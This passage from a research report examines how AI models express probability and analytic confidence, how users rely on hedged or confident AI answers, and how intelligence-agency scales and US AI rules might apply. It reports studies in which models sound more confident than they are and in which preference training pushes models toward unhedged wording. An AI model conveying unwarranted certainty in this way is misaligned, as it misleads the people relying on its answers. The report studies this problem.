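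### Forecasts

Counting answers can badly misstate a model's confidence in a forecast. If a model assigns the incumbent a 70 percent chance of winning an election and someone asks in 20 separate runs who will win, it may name the incumbent in all of them. That 100 percent measures how consistently the model chooses the likelier outcome, and is a poor estimate of the outcome's probability. A developer should ask for a probability in each run and average the results.

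An advantage of forecasts is that events eventually provide a record for fitting corrections. The recalibration of Metaculus bots and the training by Turtel and colleagues both used such records, with useful gains. However, a forecast about next year can't help correct this month's report, because its outcome isn't known yet.

### Long reports and reasoning

A single confidence label doesn't suit a long report. If a report makes ten independent claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 percent. Each important claim needs its own probability, but measuring the model's internal confidence in each one is harder because the claims depend on what came before.

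Gani and colleagues studied this problem in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. They measured internal confidence in three ways: from the model's hidden states, from its token probabilities, and by restarting the reasoning at a given step ten times to see whether the model took the same step again. On a set of very difficult expert questions, the open model QwQ-32B answered 11 percent correctly, but its average internal confidence was 82, 61 or 70 percent, depending on the method. On ODNI's scale, 82 percent is "very likely" and the other two figures are "likely".

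These averages are for steps in the reasoning, and a model can be rightly sure of most steps and still reach a wrong answer. But someone who reads the reasoning may well judge the answer by how sure the steps sound. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, got 63 percent of a set of mathematics problems right and 6 percent of the expert questions, but the decisiveness of its language fell only from 83 to 68 percent.

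Models with reasoning training were no more faithful than matched models without it, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed on them. A developer who wants a probability for the final answer should therefore measure it separately rather than infer it from the tone of the reasoning.

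## How people respond to confidence stated by an AI

Most people trust an AI's answer less when the AI hedges. This improves their decisions only if the AI tends to hedge when its answer is wrong, or if people can look for the right answer elsewhere.

### What people believe about an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw only the text, not the model's internal confidence.

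The 122 participants who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one higher about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so it contained useful information about the models' mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

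People may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions fairly evenly over the levels of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. People used to an assistant that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set even if their expectations suited everyday use. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

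The other 179 participants read versions of the model's answers that included the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the confidence phrase. Participants were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not make them better at spotting errors. An accurate "likely" at the top of a long, fluent explanation may therefore lose some of its effect.

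Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by analyzing only the responses where the two happened to match. For example, they kept doubtful answers that came with "not sure". For these responses, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant saw matched wording throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on it.

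But better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and 82 percent of these were the same as the model's. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right 39 percent of the time. Matched wording helped people recognize a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

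### Following right and wrong advice

Following an AI's advice is good only when the advice is right, so researchers distinguish four cases, shown below for a yes-or-no question.

| | User gives the AI's answer | User gives the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | appropriate reliance (user is right) | underreliance (user is wrong) |
| AI is wrong | overreliance (user is wrong) | appropriate rejection (user is right) |

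A format that makes people follow the AI more often helps them when the AI is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Researchers can't separate these two effects by asking people in a survey how much they trust the AI.

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 participants eight difficult medical questions and let them search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine, and the researchers chose these answers so that half were wrong. Some participants saw only answers without hedges. For others, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

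| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Correct overall | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 74% | not asked |
| Plain answers | 89% | 67% | 64% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 89% | 60% | 68% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 90% | 52% | 73% | 2.91 |

The percentages are estimates from statistical models, so those for right and wrong answers don't average exactly to the overall percentages. The first row shows how often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it.

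People who saw plain answers were less accurate than people with no AI. First-person hedges recovered most of the loss, but they also made people least willing to use the system. A company that chose its wording by asking users which system they would like to use would therefore reject the version that left them most accurate. The differences between plain answers and first-person hedges in accuracy and willingness to use the system are statistically significant, but the 5-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge is not.

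The poor result for plain answers depends on the AI being wrong half the time. Plain answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would benefit from plain answers once it was right more than about 75 percent of the time (31.7 / (10.6 + 31.7)). With first-person hedges, that threshold falls to about 58 percent.

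It may seem strange that random hedges helped at all, since they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because half of the answers were wrong and people could check. An impersonal hedge reduced accuracy by 11.7 points when the answer was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the answer was wrong. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the hedge therefore helps when

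15.2 × (1 − p) > 11.7 × p

or when p is below about 57 percent. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives about 70 percent. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them have large margins of error. But they suggest that a blunt "it's unclear" would do more harm than good on an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right. This is an argument for a graded scale, which could express some doubt about such an answer without discouraging people from using it.

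First-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group still answered correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the other two AI groups. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often attributed them to the system's limitations, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed them to conflicting sources or a hard question. "I'm not sure" may therefore work partly as a warning about the whole system. Such a warning was useful in this study, but would be less useful with an accurate assistant.

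### Where the hedges fall

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on the AI about 90 percent of the time when the opening was confident, and just as often when it was a plain "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time.

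An assistant that labels only its doubtful claims may seem sure of the rest. The same problem can arise with an official scale, because a summary that marks one judgment as "likely" and leaves the next unmarked could make the second seem almost certain.

Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds in which they saw full answers and chose whether to rely on them or look the answer up. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. After each round, they learned whether they had chosen well. When every confident answer was right and every hedged one was wrong, players made the right choice 97 percent of the time.

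In another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People made the right choice 76 percent of the time then, and 86 percent in the last 30 rounds, when the wording was accurate again. A third group saw five hedged answers that were right. This group scored 66 percent at first but recovered to 98 percent. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier study by Dhuliawala and colleagues found the same difference with numerical confidence, so switching to numbers probably wouldn't prevent the lasting damage from early overconfidence.

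The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying. Real hedges are also much less reliable than the ones in this game. Still, the result suggests that a developer should correct an overconfident system before releasing it, since a later correction may not restore users' judgment.

Training can make models sound more confident. Zhou and colleagues found that raters chose hedged texts somewhat less often than plain ones in the data developers use to teach models what people prefer. A reward model trained on such data scored plain answers 4.03 on average and hedged ones −1.86. If raters also disliked "likely", training on their preferences would push a model away from an official probability scale, even though vague wording can protect the model from blame.

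A more recent experiment tested how much the placement of hedges matters. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a human player describes a piece, and the AI picks one and reports what it did, but the human can't see the AI's choice. Participants took the human player's role and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece.

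With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78 percent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the piece to the messages, and a hedge when they knew the move was wrong. Participants in that condition accepted only 36 percent of the wrong moves but still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

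No real system can reliably identify its wrong moves, so the researchers also placed the hedges according to the model's uncertainty. That uncertainty was higher for a wrong move than for a right one only about 55 percent of the time. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

This seems to clash with the results for Kim's random hedges. Poelitz and colleagues say those hedges lowered reliance without improving accuracy, but the first-person version did improve accuracy. A better explanation for the difference is that Kim's participants could search the web when a hedge made them suspicious, while the puzzle participants had little to go on besides the message.

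Poelitz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores led people to follow high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. Decisions didn't improve, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. An intelligence officer who can request another source would probably benefit more from an accurate "unlikely" than someone who can only consult the AI.

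### Labels, percentages and explanations

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of formats. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one conversation in which a chatbot gave a right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw confidence labelled as high or low, some saw it given as 85 or 30 percent, and others saw source icons, either alone or with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". A control group saw none of these.

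The confidence indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were skeptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator. The experiment measured opinions rather than decisions, and each participant had only one conversation, so they couldn't learn whether answers marked 85 percent were right about that often. The small effects are weak evidence about how people would use a percentage they saw every day.

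Most of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels, but they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again.

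An "85%" under an answer is thus ambiguous in a way that "an 85 percent chance that this date is correct" is not. The longer wording should prevent at least some of these misunderstandings, though Warren and colleagues did not test it. Saying whether a person or program has checked the claim would also help.

*Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key* (Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes, 2025) compared how numerical explanations, verbal explanations and both together affected people's decisions. The 441 participants worked with an algorithm that sorted cases into categories. Numerical certainty helped them notice doubtful and wrong advice, but they relied on the advice much less than the stated certainty justified. Verbal explanations increased both their reliance and the risk that they would follow bad advice. Giving both kinds of explanation increased reliance further and made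 blind trust worse.

The words in this experiment were explanations of the kind a language model might write, rather than terms such as "likely". The result is therefore weak evidence about whether to print "likely" next to "55 to 80 percent", although at first it seems to count against this combined format. It is closer to Steyvers and colleagues' finding that long explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and it is a good reason to be careful with explanations.

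People are reluctant to act on the stated certainty, yet the usual worry about numbers is false precision, which leads people to trust them too much. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes false precision as a particular risk when the numbers come from machines. People can make both mistakes at once, by taking 83 percent to be an exact measurement and still acting as if it were 65. Readers of climate reports discounted "very likely" in much the same way.

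More detailed displays aren't necessarily safer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues on individual words, on relations within an answer and on the answer as a whole. Cues on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Cues on relations led people to click fewer links, search the web less and report relying more on the AI. Some users apparently treated the display as a substitute for checking, like the interviewee who thought high confidence meant the work was done.

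An AI's stated confidence also affects how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence at around 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference. Kim's participants were also less sure of their final answers when the AI hedged. This response is sensible if the AI's confidence is informative, but an overconfident assistant could make an official more confident in a wrong decision.

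### Professionals

Experiments in which intelligence analysts or military staff act on an AI's stated confidence are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from medicine and concerns explanations and trust rather than probability terms.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Written explanations made them rely on the AI too much, but less so when combined with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced its advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists who trusted the AI system more were better at following its right advice but worse at resisting its wrong advice. Trust explained only about 6 percent of the differences in how strongly they relied on the system.

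Expertise evidently doesn't protect people from a persuasive explanation. Accurate confidence statements could still be more useful to experts, because a specialist who learns that the AI is unsure can often reach a better answer alone. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study couldn't, so the lack of improvement in their decisions probably understates how much a good confidence term could help an analyst.

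Few studies have examined how AI systems communicate certainty. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three, with an average of 151 participants. Another review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, lists as an open question whether an AI's confidence is better shown as a range or as a rating from low to high. It also calls for direct comparisons between AI and human advisers.

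### AI and human advisers

Nakamura and Kimura (2026), in *How can AI probabilities be informative?*, asked 222 students to rate 23 verbal and numerical statements of the probability that a stock price would rise. Some students read that the statements came from an AI, and others that they came from a human expert. Both groups found very high and very low probabilities more informative than middling ones. In a model fitted to the ratings, students who thought the source was an AI appeared to give the statements less weight and to start from a lower expectation that the stock would rise.

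This caution seems to contradict the overestimates Steyvers and colleagues found, but the tasks were very different. An exam answer comes with a fluent explanation that can impress people, and most don't know enough to challenge it, whereas a bare probability about the stock market has no explanation to impress them. The students also rated how informative the statements were and made no decisions.

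In other respects, people treat AI and human advisers much alike. They rely less on advice when it is hedged, and many would rather receive numbers than words.

The findings conflict most clearly on what happens after people learn the outcome. With human forecasters, the choice between words and numbers seemed to affect credibility only after the outcome was known, and in Collins and Mandel's experiments only for low probabilities. With Warren and colleagues' chatbot, the indicators mattered slightly before people knew the outcome and not at all afterwards.

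The kind of question may explain this. If a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, people can still disagree about whether the forecast was bad, and its wording influences their judgment. They have no such room to disagree when a chatbot gets a sum wrong. An AI that makes forecasts might therefore gain or lose credibility through its wording, as human forecasters do, but Warren and colleagues' experiment did not test this because it included no forecasts.

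Verbal probabilities may also mislead people who consult more than one assistant. *Towards Effective Management of Verbal Probability Expressions Using a Co-Learning Approach* (Fleiner and Vennekens, 2024) cites a finding that people who hear "likely" from two advisers conclude that the event is "very likely". This can be reasonable if the advisers have independent evidence. Two assistants trained on much the same text often won't, so the second "likely" may add almost no information.

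None of the experiments with AI answers described here used ODNI's scale, the British Yardstick or NATO's scale. Most compared confident wording with doubtful wording, and Steyvers and colleagues added only "somewhat sure" in between. Many of the distinctions in official scales fall in that middle range, where people may well disagree most. Zhou and colleagues found that participants differed in whether they relied on phrases of partial certainty.

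Fleiner and Vennekens propose using NATO's scale with an AI, but they don't test the proposal. Their paper is a literature review with a fictional example, in which a technician repairing a phone uses NATO's terms to describe what might be wrong with it. The AI learns what the technician means by each term and begins to repeat the statements with numbers, which the technician can correct. Eventually both use only numbers. The scale is meant to help the AI understand the person's uncertainty until the person no longer needs the terms.

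## Whether an AI can rate the basis of its own judgment

The experiments with AI answers were about likelihood, but intelligence agencies also rate analytic confidence, meaning how sound the basis for a probability is. An AI system could compute some of the facts behind such a rating, such as how much its estimate changes when a source is removed. Other parts, such as whether a source is lying, would be the system's opinion. American agencies have never settled what the rating means, so analytic confidence is a weaker model for AI systems than the probability scale.

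### What the rating covers

Britain's criteria are more explicit. PHIA's evaluation tool has three categories. "Information base" covers the information and sources behind an assessment, and "analytical rigour" covers how the analysts examined them. "Complexity and volatility" covers the subject itself, including how quickly the situation is changing. An assessment of a fast-moving battle might therefore deserve a lower rating than one with equally good sources about a front that hasn't moved for a year.

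A written statement supports the rating by giving the specific source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, what could increase confidence. This is much more useful to an official than the word "low" alone. An invented example is "Our confidence is low because our only source on the militia's plans left the group in March. A recent photograph of its camp would help."

ODNI says that analysts may base their confidence in a judgment on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. A separate standard lists factors that can affect a source's quality, such as its age, completeness, access, motives, possible bias and the chance of deception. ODNI's directive gives no method for turning these factors into a rating of "high", "moderate" or "low".

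### Two rockets with even odds

Suppose a country's old rocket has succeeded in 50 of its 100 launches. Its new rocket has never flown, and an analyst knows nothing else about it. The analyst could reasonably give each rocket a 50 percent chance of success on its next launch, but only the old rocket's figure is based on evidence from past launches.

A Beta distribution can express this difference. It describes how plausible each success rate is, using two numbers, a and b, that work like counts of successes and failures. An analyst who finds every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible starts with a = 1 and b = 1, then adds 1 to a for each success and 1 to b for each failure. The probability that the next launch succeeds is a / (a + b).

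| | Old rocket | New rocket |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 51 and 51 | 1 and 1 |
| Probability for the next launch | 50% | 50% |
| Range that holds the true success rate with 90% probability | 42–58% | 5–95% |
| Probability after one more success | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Probability after three more successes | 51.4% | 80% |

If p is the current probability and n is a + b, one more success raises the estimate by (1 − p)/(n + 1), and one more failure lowers it by p/(n + 1). When n is large, new evidence will hardly move the estimate, which is one reasonable meaning of high confidence.

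The difference matters only to somebody who can wait before betting, because both rockets have the same chance of success on the next launch. Suppose a satellite's owner gains $40 million from a successful launch and loses $60 million from a failed one, so that launching pays on average only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. Neither rocket's chance is that high yet. One test flight of the old rocket couldn't change the owner's decision, since even a success would raise its probability to only 50.5 percent. A successful test of the new rocket would raise its probability to 66.7 percent and make a launch worth $6.7 million on average. The chance of that success is one half, so waiting for the test is worth about $3.3 million.

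Volatility makes a past record a poorer guide to the next launch. If engineers replaced the old rocket's engine last year, the analyst might count each past launch as a tenth of a launch, which makes a and b both 6. One success would then raise the estimate to 53.8 percent. The analyst would have to defend the figure of one tenth, because the data don't supply it.

How far an estimate could move also depends on what evidence anyone can realistically collect. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any probability for that is largely speculation, but a few more months of study would probably not change it much. They therefore divide analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability,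 and how much new information might change it. A single rating would hide that the war estimate rests on weak evidence but is unlikely to change much.

### How American agencies have used the rating

ODNI (2024) released a short history of confidence levels by researchers at the National Intelligence University, covering events up to April 2019. It proposes reforms but is not a statistical audit, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happened.

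American intelligence reports seldom gave explicit confidence levels before the early 2000s. The levels then became more common but still had no clear definition. After the failure over Iraq's weapons, Congress required the agencies to express confidence properly, and the 2007 version of ICD 203 told analysts to state a level and explain the basis for it, but didn't define the levels. Most agencies adopted the same three levels, and all of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception, so the same evidence could support "high" confidence at one agency and "moderate" confidence at another.

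Senior officials complained the statements were confusing. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that led to the current rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The confusion continued, and agencies were still revising their instructions in December 2018. The researchers also thought most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default. If so, the rating conveyed very little, much like Assistant B's 60 percent for every claim.

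The October 2002 estimate on Iraq shows how damaging the ambiguity can be. Analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs and in some areas expanding them. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a probability of about 90 percent, or one of about 60 percent with most analysts agreeing that the judgment was likely to be correct. Those probabilities imply very different cases for an invasion, but there was little discussion of the phrase at the time. Michael Morell, later deputy director of the CIA, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

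Analysts can report low confidence in a judgment they hardly doubt. The university's researchers call this combination nonsensical, giving the example of an "almost certain" invasion judged with low confidence, but Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a real case much like it. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush about a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that it was part of a weapons program, but he gave the judgment low confidence because the agency couldn't find the program's other parts. Bush, whose policy allowed preemptive strikes only against imminent threats, decided not to attack.

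Whether Hayden's combination makes sense depends on what low confidence means. If it means that the estimate could easily change a lot, the researchers are right. A consistent analyst's probability today equals the average of the probabilities the analyst expects to hold later. An analyst at 97 percent must therefore expect an average doubt of 3 percent later, so the chance of falling to 50 percent or below is at most 3/50, or 6 percent. But if low confidence means that the judgment rests on background knowledge, with little direct evidence about this particular site, the combination is coherent.

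### Whether people can tell the parts apart

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three parts on 223 national security professionals at the National War College, which teaches mid-career military officers and civilian officials. Participants read about three proposals, including a raid to free hostages who might not be in the suspected compound. They were given different probabilities (60 or 75 percent in the hostage case) and different descriptions of the three parts: whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

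Each part affected at least two of the four opinions participants gave about a proposal. The possibility of change had its largest effect on willingness to wait, as it should. The table shows the average support for gathering more information first, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | More study could change the estimate | More study is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement among analysts | 5.32 | 5.01 |
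| Little disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement made officials want to wait when more study was unlikely to help, but had no detectable effect when more study could help. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, though it is hard to see what the officials hoped to learn by waiting.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated the three parts separately. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and how the ratings differed depended on the question. On Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election, for example, people reported better evidence and more stable views than usual, but also more room for disagreement.

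These results are more encouraging than Irwin and Mandel's finding that a confidence rating shifts readers' probability estimates when it should only widen the range around them. But Friedman and Zeckhauser asked the professionals about decisions, not probabilities. "Little reliable evidence" may also have made the professionals think the hostages were less likely to be there. Participants read a phrase about each part, which may have been easier to understand than the single label a report usually gives.

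### What a program could compute

An AI system that retrieves documents before it answers can keep a record of them, and a program can use that record to work out parts of the rating without relying on the model's own assessment. The table applies the British and American criteria to such a system.

| Criterion | What a program could compute | What the model could only assert |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of evidence | number of sources retrieved | whether an important source is missing |
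| Age | dates of publication | whether old information still holds |
| Independence | copied passages and shared citations | whether two reports rely on the same unnamed official |
| Reliability | a source's record on claims that someone has checked | motives, access and deception |
| Analytical rigour | whether the system searched for contrary evidence | whether it reasoned well about what it found |
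| Complexity and volatility | how much estimates on similar questions moved in the past | whether this case will break the pattern |

Counting sources is easy, but the count is misleading when they copy one another. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Five news articles with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. A program can catch copied text, but two reporters who spoke to the same official may not share a sentence, so ρ will be partly a guess. The count can also be too harsh. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to it as a criterion because one conclusive source may be enough, as one credible eyewitness can be in a trial.

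Removing sources comes closer to measuring what the rating is meant to describe. A program deletes one source at a time, asks the AI for the probability again, and records the change. For example, the question might be whether a factory has resumed production.

| Sources available to the system | Probability |
|---|---|
| All four | 75% |
| All except the satellite image | 45% |
| All except newspaper A | 74% |
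| All except newspaper B, which copied A | 75% |
| All except both newspapers | 60% |
| All except the trade figures | 68% |
| None | 40% |

The estimate depends mostly on the satellite image. Each newspaper seems not to matter when the program removes it alone, because the other still carries the story, but removing both changes the estimate by 15 points. A program should therefore remove sources with a common origin as a group.

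The 7-point drop when the trade figures are removed may be due to chance. If the model's answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 3.6. Changes smaller than about 7 points are then hard to distinguish from noise. Ten runs for each of the seven rows would take 70 queries per claim, which is practical for an important judgment but probably not for every sentence in a report.

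The last row matters most when the model's training already favors an answer. If the system had given 75 percent even with no sources, removing any one source might not change the estimate, so it would look very stable. But it would rest on the model's training, where the evidence is hard to trace or date. Readers should know this, because the model would then resemble an analyst with a strong prior belief.

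Agreement across samples is of limited use here because the share of runs that agree is already an estimate of likelihood. A program that also used it to award "high confidence" would be counting the same information twice. It could instead have each run give a probability and measure the spread. Twenty answers of 50 percent have the same average as an even mixture of 20s and 80s, but the mixture suggests that the evidence supports more than one reading. A narrow spread doesn't prove that the basis is good, though, since a model with no information about the new rocket might answer 50 percent all 20 times.

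A program can measure a forecast's volatility only from past data. It could check how far its probabilities on similar questions typically moved within a month. This would distinguish a frozen conflict from an active one, but it would miss the sudden changes that intelligence agencies most want to anticipate. Volatility hardly applies to a settled fact, such as the date of a treaty.

### Asking the model instead

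A developer could skip these computations and have the model read the evidence and grade it. Recent models respond to the quality of evidence, at least in the probabilities they give. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that stronger evidence significantly raised both the confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated and how consistently each model answered across samples. Token probabilities were a poorer guide, and in GPT-4o they didn't properly reflect how specific the evidence was or how credible its source was.

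*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found something similar in a newer model. GPT-5.5's confidence in a diagnosis varied with the strength of the evidence and the quality of the information. The model always chose correctly between the two possible diagnoses, so the researchers couldn't test whether its less confident answers were more likely to be wrong. The study also used few cases and only one pair of diagnoses.

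Neither result shows that a model can rate the basis for an answer separately from the answer's probability, because good evidence for an answer should also raise its probability. A harder test is a case like the old rocket, where a hundred launches leave the probability at 50 percent and should raise only the rating of the basis.

Asking a model directly for a grade seems to work badly. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the strength of evidence can be recovered from a model's representations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, but not from the grades it states. If the same is true outside medicine, a developer with access to those numbers could get a better rating from them than from the model's own words. In Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 tended to choose middling terms, which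 also suggests that direct requests work badly. Human analysts who default to "moderate" have much the same fault.

Some systems already use such judgments as an intermediate step. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to weight aspects of a question by "evidence quality", including whether research and documented cases exist, and another that has a model criticize the weights. The prompts supply the question and a list of aspects but no documents, so the weights are the model's opinion of evidence it hasn't been shown. They may still serve the paper's purpose, which is to help the system decide when to decline to answer. But a reader who saw them as a confidence rating would probably assume somebody had checked the sources.

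### Two meanings of "high confidence"

In research on language models, including *From Evidence to Belief* and the study of GPT-5.5, "confidence" mostly means likelihood. Officials sometimes use the word the same way. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that in the Abbottabad debate, a "confidence level" of about 80 percent meant the chance that bin Laden was in the compound.

The two meanings can lead to opposite labels for the same judgment:

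| Judgment | Label in machine learning | Label in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The old rocket's next launch will succeed (50%, from 100 launches) | low confidence | high confidence |
| Al-Kibar is part of a weapons program (nearly certain, with little direct evidence) | high confidence | low confidence |

Suppose a developer has an AI system print "high confidence" whenever its probability is above 90 percent. An intelligence officer could take the label to mean that several good sources support the answer, though the system may have consulted none. Conversely, an assistant that summarizes Hayden's judgment might read "low confidence" as a low probability and report that the reactor is probably civilian. A system could avoid both errors by leaving out the word "confidence" and writing, "There is a 95 percent chance that the factory has reopened. The main evidence is one satellite image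 from May."

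## A reporting rule for AI systems, and how to test it

ICD 203 requires American analysts to use one of its probability terms in a finished report, so an analyst couldn't write "There is a 95 percent chance that the factory has reopened." It is less clear whether an AI system working for the analyst may write it. The American directive on AI in intelligence and a pending bill would both have agencies disclose when they used AI, but neither specifies how an AI system should state a probability. An agency that buys such a system therefore has to write its own rule and test whether the system follows it.

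### What American rules ask of AI output

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505) covers AI that the intelligence agencies build, buy or use. It cites a presidential memorandum of 24 October 2024, so it dates from then or later. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet the standards in ICD 203 and in a companion directive on sourcing. The analyst is thus still responsible for using the official terms. For example, an AI system could report 72 percent, and the analyst could turn that into "likely".

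ODNI also holds staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its output. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. Most of these rules don't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

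Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would turn much of ICD 203 into law. Any report that draws on all sources of intelligence would have to express likelihood in one of the directive's sets of terms. The bill doesn't list the terms or their ranges, which would remain in the directive. Each report would also need a section explaining, among other things, its sources and uncertainties, unless it is shorter than 300 words or part of the President's daily briefing. A 200-word alert drafted by an AI system would have to use the official terms but could leave out that section.

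Section 706, which deals with AI more directly, covers intelligence that could help select targets for lethal attack. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Director of National Intelligence would have to require a label on AI outputs used to develop such intelligence. The label would state that AI was used, identify the system or model and the task it did, and name a contact who can answer questions about the system's data and performance. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later handles the output.

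The list of contents doesn't include a confidence statement. Suppose a model identifies a vehicle in a photograph as a missile launcher. An officer would learn from the label whom to call, but not whether the identification has a 60 or a 98 percent chance of being right, and in an urgent case there may be no time to call.

Two other sections are more relevant. Section 702 would require the Director to report to Congress on whether and how agencies tell users about the limits of AI tools in targeting. Its examples are the training data's cutoff date, the databases a tool can access and the tasks it is approved for, but not how often its answers are right. Section 703 would create a process for reviewing how the agencies test AI, which could include a test of probability terms.

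The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. In early September, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still the committee's written report of 5 August. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) had passed its own version on 20 July, so the two chambers would have to agree on a text. They might do this through the annual defense bill, which carried the previous year's act (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*). But the House passed that bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

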